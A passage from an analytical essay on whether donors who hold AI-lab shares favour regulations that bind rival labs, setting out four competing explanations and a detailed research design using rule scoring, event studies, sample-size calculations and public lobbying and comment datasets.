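Pause groups may receive little money partly because there are few of them. Tallinn's 2025 list covers 89 organisations, but a donor who wanted to spend $10 million on pause campaigns would struggle to find enough established groups to take it. A lack of applicants can't be the whole explanation, because PauseAI US seems to have sought money from Tallinn's fund, the SFF, and been unhappy with the result. It advertised its project on the crowdfunding site Manifund with the line "SFF main round did us dirty!"

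Donors may also doubt that the campaigns will work. Effective altruists usually look for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, meaning that extra money can achieve something. A pause campaign is clearly neglected, and it is important if advanced AI is as dangerous as the campaign's supporters fear, but it is much less clearly tractable. Even people who want a halt may prefer to pay for research, books or quiet meetings with officials rather than street protests. Two advisers on the 2025 panel, Soares and Bourgon, shared PauseAI's goal, and one enthusiast can be enough to secure a grant. If PauseAI applied that year, its absence from the list looks more like doubt about the group than loyalty to Anthropic.

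US tax law is a weaker explanation. A charity that chooses the usual spending test may devote 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending to lobbying, and a falling share after that. A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, and only a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators. These limits restrict a group that relies on mass campaigns more than a think tank that briefs officials. But a general call to pause AI doesn't count as lobbying unless it concerns specific legislation, and the same limits apply to a charity that lobbies for chip export controls, so they don't explain why donors would favour one kind of rule over the other.

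Donors can also avoid the limits by giving to a 501(c)(4), though they lose the tax deduction. Tallinn's 2024 grants included $2.6 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, slightly more than he gave the charity it grew out of. He is Estonian and presumably cares less about a US deduction than an Anthropic employee does. Employees who have put their shares into a charitable account have less choice, because that money must go to charity. Much of the staff's wealth may therefore go to research and education, whatever the employees think of a pause.

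## How the pattern could be tested

Suppose a researcher finds that 60% of the policy grants from people with lab shares support rules that bind rival labs, compared with 40% of the grants from other donors. Financial interest is only one of at least four possible explanations for this gap, though critics would probably see the gap as confirmation of it. To separate the explanations, the researcher has to look for cases where they predict different grants.

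### Four explanations for a tilt

Donors with shares in AI labs may want to protect the value of those shares. They may believe that rules such as chip controls reduce danger the most. They may prefer rules that can pass, and export controls already have support in both parties. Or they may adopt their colleagues' views, out of loyalty or because they hear few other opinions.

| Explanation | Event that should change the donor's giving | Expected change |
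|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | The donor sells all their lab shares but keeps the job | Less for rival-binding rules, more for self-binding ones |
| Belief about risk | Strong new evidence shows that a self-binding rule prevents harm | More for that rule |
| Preference for what can pass | A self-binding bill gains most of the votes it needs | More for that bill |
| Loyalty to colleagues | The donor moves to another lab but keeps the old shares | A shift towards the new colleagues' views |

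The third event is especially useful. A donor who wants results should give more to a bill that binds their own firm once the bill has a real chance of passing, while a donor who is protecting shares has more reason to fund its opponents.

Experts have offered a similar range of explanations for why companies support regulation. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). None of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. One thought some companies that support regulation might really care about public safety. Another suspected that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to catch up. A third thought companies might support rules to gain a political advantage while their competitors were doing something unpopular.

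Most of the experts were more worried about weak rules, or none at all. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of them the expert doubted that it mattered. One said AI companies weren't yet seeking protection from competition because they hadn't made a commercial success of their products. That reason is out of date, now that Anthropic earns billions of dollars a year. The other thought regulatory barriers are irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars. That still holds for small startups, but not for well-funded competitors such as Google or Moonshot.

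### Listing and scoring the rules

A study should begin with a list of every AI rule that US legislators or agencies seriously considered in a given period, including those that failed and those that no donor funded. A list built from grants would omit the neglected rules, and neglect is half of the critics' claim. Researchers should also list each bill's provisions separately where they can, because a bill like Illinois's SB 3444 combined transparency duties with a liability shield.

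How researchers collect cases can greatly change the result. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 ways companies might capture regulation, and counted 249 instances. They found lobbying in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection compiled by experts, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. A list of donations taken from news stories could be just as misleading, because journalists write about gifts that look suspicious.

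Two panels would then score each rule without knowing who had funded work on it. One panel, mostly economists and industry analysts, would estimate how the rule changes each lab's profits, including any profit from sales the lab wins from competitors. The other would estimate how much the rule reduces the risk of serious harm. Separate panels help because someone who thinks a rule is protectionist may also underrate its effect on safety.

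The scores might look like these invented examples, which rate profits from −3 to +3 and risk reduction from 0 to 10.

| Rule | Effect on Anthropic's profits | Effect on Mistral's profits | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China | +2 | +1 | 6 |
| Strict liability | −2 | −2 | 6 |
| Limit on open-weight models | +1 | −3 | 4 |
| Publishing reports that most labs already publish | 0 | −1 | 2 |

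Chip controls and strict liability have the same risk score here, so a donor who agreed with the raters about risk and cared only about risk would support both equally. If Anthropic shareholders mostly fund work on chip controls, they either disagree with the raters or care about something besides risk. The limit on open-weight models is also a useful test, because it would help one lab's shareholders and hurt the other's.

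Blinding will be imperfect, since most experts know that Anthropic supports chip controls. Removing company names and mixing in hypothetical rules would help a little. A bigger weakness is that the risk score reflects the raters' beliefs, while a donor may sincerely think that chip controls matter far more than strict liability. Researchers should also look for anything donors wrote about risk before they had shares, and check whether the result holds using only raters who worry a lot about China.

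Raters will also disagree with each other. Two members of Birhane and colleagues' team read each article independently. Their labels matched exactly for 21 of the 100 articles, overlapped for another 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They then settled the differences by discussion, which is reasonable for a descriptive study. In a test of motive, a confident rater could sway the others, so it would be safer to average the independent scores:

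reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the correlation between any two raters' scores. If r is 0.3, the average of ten raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.81, which is good enough for most purposes.

### Linking gifts to rules

A grant for a report on export controls is easy to classify, but many grants fund a group's general work. Researchers could divide such a grant according to how the group spent its budget in the year before receiving it. If the group spent half on export controls, three tenths on transparency laws and a fifth on technical research, a $1 million grant would count as $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000 for those areas. They should use the year before the grant because the group may change its work afterwards to please the donor, and whether it does is a separate question.

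Political gifts are harder to classify. A donor to Alex Bores may have liked his AI bill or his views on something else, so some gifts will have to stay unclassified. Company lobbying belongs in a separate dataset because it isn't evidence of what individual shareholders want. It helps to establish the employer's position, which researchers need to test the loyalty explanation.

They also need to allow for the number of groups that want money. If five groups work on chip controls and one campaigns for a pause, a donor who picked groups at random would make five times as many grants for chip controls. Once they have counted the available groups, researchers can estimate how donors respond to each feature of a rule:

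chance of funding a rule = a + b × effect on the lab's profits + c × risk reduction + d × chance of passing + e × employer's support

The critics' claim is mainly about b. If b is positive, donors favour rules that help the lab over otherwise equal rules. Donors without shares have no lab of their own, so for them researchers could also use the effect on Anthropic's profits and leave out the last term. Their b would measure how much people with nothing at stake favour the same rules. Subtracting it from the shareholders' b gives the best estimate of how much the shares add to this preference.

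### Which donors to compare

The most obvious test is to compare donors who own lab shares with people who fund AI safety but own none. Beliefs also influence who joins a lab, so a gap between the groups may have existed before anyone received shares. The comparison could also hide an effect of the shares, because shared advisers and hopes of Anthropic money could make the two groups' giving more similar.

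Comparing staff of different labs avoids some of this, because most of them work in AI and are fairly rich. If financial interest matters, Anthropic's staff should favour limits on open-weight models more than Mistral's do. But people also choose labs whose views they share, and then hear those views at work. A change in a lab's products is more informative. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, which gave its staff a new reason to oppose such limits while most of them stayed in the same jobs. Researchers could compare their donations before and after the release with those of Anthropic's staff, although there may be too few donations from before it.

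The best comparison is probably the same donor before and after selling shares, since a person's character and long-held beliefs don't change on the day of a sale. It still has several problems:

- Selling gives the donor cash, so total giving may rise. Researchers should look at how the donor divides the money between rules, not at the amount.
- Most Anthropic staff will become free to sell at about the same time in spring 2027, when Congress may be debating different bills. Colleagues who keep their shares can serve as a comparison group.
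- Someone who has lost faith in Anthropic may sell the shares and start funding its critics for the same reason. Sales that donors scheduled months in advance would reduce this problem.
- Donors often fund the same groups for years out of habit, so any change could be slow.

Directors and senior executives of listed US companies must publicly report their trades, but ordinary employees don't have to. Most donors in the study would therefore have to volunteer their records, and people who suspect that money has influenced them may be less willing to do so.

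An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could give lab employees $1,000 each to divide between charities that work on different rules, after reminding a randomly chosen half of them what their shares are worth. If the reminder moved money towards charities working on rules that bind competitors, the employees' beliefs or friendships couldn't explain the difference. As in the Israeli experiment with financial assets, the sums would be small, and people might behave differently with $10 million.

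### Estimating a rule's cost from share prices

Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can check the raters' profit scores with an event study, which measures how a share price reacts to news. The share's abnormal return is its actual return minus the return that would be normal given what the market did that day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Both constants come from past prices. β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move.

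Suppose a Senate committee approves a strict liability bill, and Anthropic's shares fall by 3% that day while the market falls by 1%. If β is 1.5 and α is zero, the shares would normally have fallen by 1.5%, so their abnormal return is −1.5%. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, that is a loss of $22.5 billion. If the vote raised the bill's chance of becoming law from 20% to 40%, the abnormal return reflects only a fifth of the bill's full effect, so the full effect would be a fall of about 7.5%.

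One day's result is weak evidence because share prices move for many other reasons. Anthropic's share price fell by almost 10% in the two trading days after its first close. If the standard deviation of its abnormal returns is 3%, a fall of at least 1.5% would happen by chance on nearly a third of ordinary days. Researchers would need more than 30 similar events to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of that size. Investors may also have expected the committee's vote, in which case the price would have moved before it.

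A reliable estimate of β usually takes 100 or more days of trading, so researchers will have to wait until about May 2027. Most of the lockup on staff shares ends around the same time, and heavy selling could then move the price by itself. The order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 would have been a good event to study, because it was sudden and applied to one company, but Anthropic wasn't yet listed.

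The method also works badly for Anthropic's competitors, because OpenAI has no listed shares and Alphabet's share price depends mostly on its other businesses. Share prices can therefore help show whether a rule hurts Anthropic, but raters will still have to judge how much it hurts competitors.

### How many grants a study needs

Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To tell a group that makes 60% of its grants for rival-binding rules from one that makes 40%, each group needs this many grants:

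n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives 80% power, and 0.5 is the average of the two proportions. Smaller differences need far more data. Telling 55% from 45% would take about 390 grants per group.

These numbers are right only if every grant is an independent decision, but one donor's grants tend to resemble each other. If each donor makes m grants and the correlation between them is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many grants. With ten grants per donor and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.7 times as many, or about 360 grants from 36 donors in each group. The problem is worse if one donor makes most of the grants. If one person made 50 of the 97 grants and 47 other people made one each, the whole set would give only as much information as about 11 independent grants, at the same correlation.

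No public dataset is yet close to adequate for this test. Jaan Tallinn's published grants mostly reflect the preferences of one man and his advisers. Public records of political gifts cover more donors, but still few from some labs.

Self-citation in public comments is similarly concentrated. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found that 38 of 779 commenters made 55% of all citations to commenters' own work. Their statistical models treat comments from the same organisation as related, and a study of donors could do the same for grants from the same donor.

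Researchers also have to choose whether to count grants or dollars, and the choice can change the answer. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2020), in *Polarized Pluralism*, estimated the political leanings of US interest groups from their positions on bills in Congress. They found little conservative skew when they counted every group equally, but a conservative bias when they gave more weight to groups that spent more on lobbying and political contributions. Among donors with shares in AI labs, a few founders could outweigh thousands of employees in a dollar count, so a study should report both results.

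### What the public records contain

Federal lobbying reports rarely show which side a company took. The form's instructions, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two*, call for a bill's number, title and sections of interest, and for the chamber or agency the lobbyists contacted, but not the specific office. Official House guidance on what a report must contain doesn't include support or opposition. Companies round their total spending to the nearest $10,000 and don't divide it between issues.

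Anthropic's lobbying report for the second quarter of 2026 is an example of the problem. It listed export controls among its topics, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The phrase could refer to limits on chip sales to China, which Anthropic wants to tighten, or to the June order against its own models, which the government imposed under export control law and which Anthropic wanted lifted. A program that counted the phrase as support for a rule that binds rivals might get the company's position backwards.

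Lobbying reports also combine many issues. The blogger cainhillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, describes a report of Microsoft paying a lobbying firm $60,000 for work on AI, cloud computing, privacy, government surveillance, patents and several other subjects. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that money went on AI. Keyword searches add errors, because "safety" may refer to children's use of social media, and before mid-2025 "preemption" nearly always concerned financial institutions.

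Simple counts are still useful for measuring the amount of lobbying. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched five years of lobbying reports for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 lobbyists working on these issues in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the links between lobbyists and clients. The true totals are probably higher, since a lobbying report that mentions only "energy infrastructure" may be about data centres.

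Trade groups can also hide who is lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady note that OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Data Center Coalition, which hired its own lobbyists. A coalition has to name a member only if the member pays more than $5,000 towards its lobbying in a quarter and helps direct that lobbying.

Several datasets record positions more directly. *Large-N bill positions data from MapLight.org* (Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson, 2020) describes some 130,000 positions that organisations took on bills in Congress, but the data end in 2018. *CHORUS* covers more than 13 million positions in 17 state legislatures over 25 years, which is useful because states have passed most of the laws on AI labs. In *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, Kim et al. (2025) used AI to infer positions from lobbying reports and released the resulting dataset. These datasets could help show what a lab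 or a grantee wanted. *CHORUS* also includes positions stated by individuals, some of whom may own lab shares, but researchers would have to identify the shareholders themselves.

Public comments to federal agencies contain arguments. NITRD's archive of responses on the government's 2025 AI Action Plan has 10,068 of them. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) uses public submissions to map different groups' views on AI. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 of the longer comments from 40 federal consultations on AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. This is some evidence against the idea that companies use comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

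Tran and colleagues didn't record which policy each comment supported, so their results can't show whether the comments favoured rules that bind competitors. Other researchers could add that information and check whether groups funded by Anthropic shareholders ask for the same rules as Anthropic, much as Bertrand and colleagues did for corporate foundations. Agreement alone wouldn't show that the money had changed the groups' views.

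To study individual donors, researchers have to rely mostly on election filings and tax returns, which don't reliably show who owns lab shares or who is behind a gift. Tax returns also come late. If a donor-advised fund makes a grant in January 2027, the return reporting it may not be due until November 2028. A good study would need donors or their advisers to share private records.

### Results that would count against the claim

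Researchers should say what would change their minds before they see the data. Any of these results would count against the claim that lab shares lead donors to favour rival-binding rules:

- Donors with and without lab shares fund rival-binding and self-binding rules at similar rates, once researchers have allowed for risk reduction and the chance of passing.
- Donors who sell their shares don't change how they divide their giving over the next few years, compared with colleagues who keep theirs.
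- Staff of closed and open-weight labs are equally willing to fund work on limits to open-weight models.
- Donors with the largest holdings show no more of a tilt than those with small ones.
- Many shareholders keep funding a strict liability bill after its progress has clearly lowered their lab's share price.

A small study that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists. With 97 independent grants in each group, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so even identical results in the two groups would be compatible with a fairly large real difference. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 770 grants per group.

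The two halves of the claim also need separate tests. Suppose that out of every 100 grants they make, donors without shares give 30 for rival-binding rules, 30 for self-binding rules and 40 for neutral work such as technical research, while shareholders give 30, 10 and 60. The shareholders then neglect rules that bind their own lab but don't favour rules that bind competitors. If a study left out the neutral grants, rival-binding rules would account for 75% of the shareholders' grants and 50% of the other donors' grants, and both halves of the claim would wrongly appear to be true.
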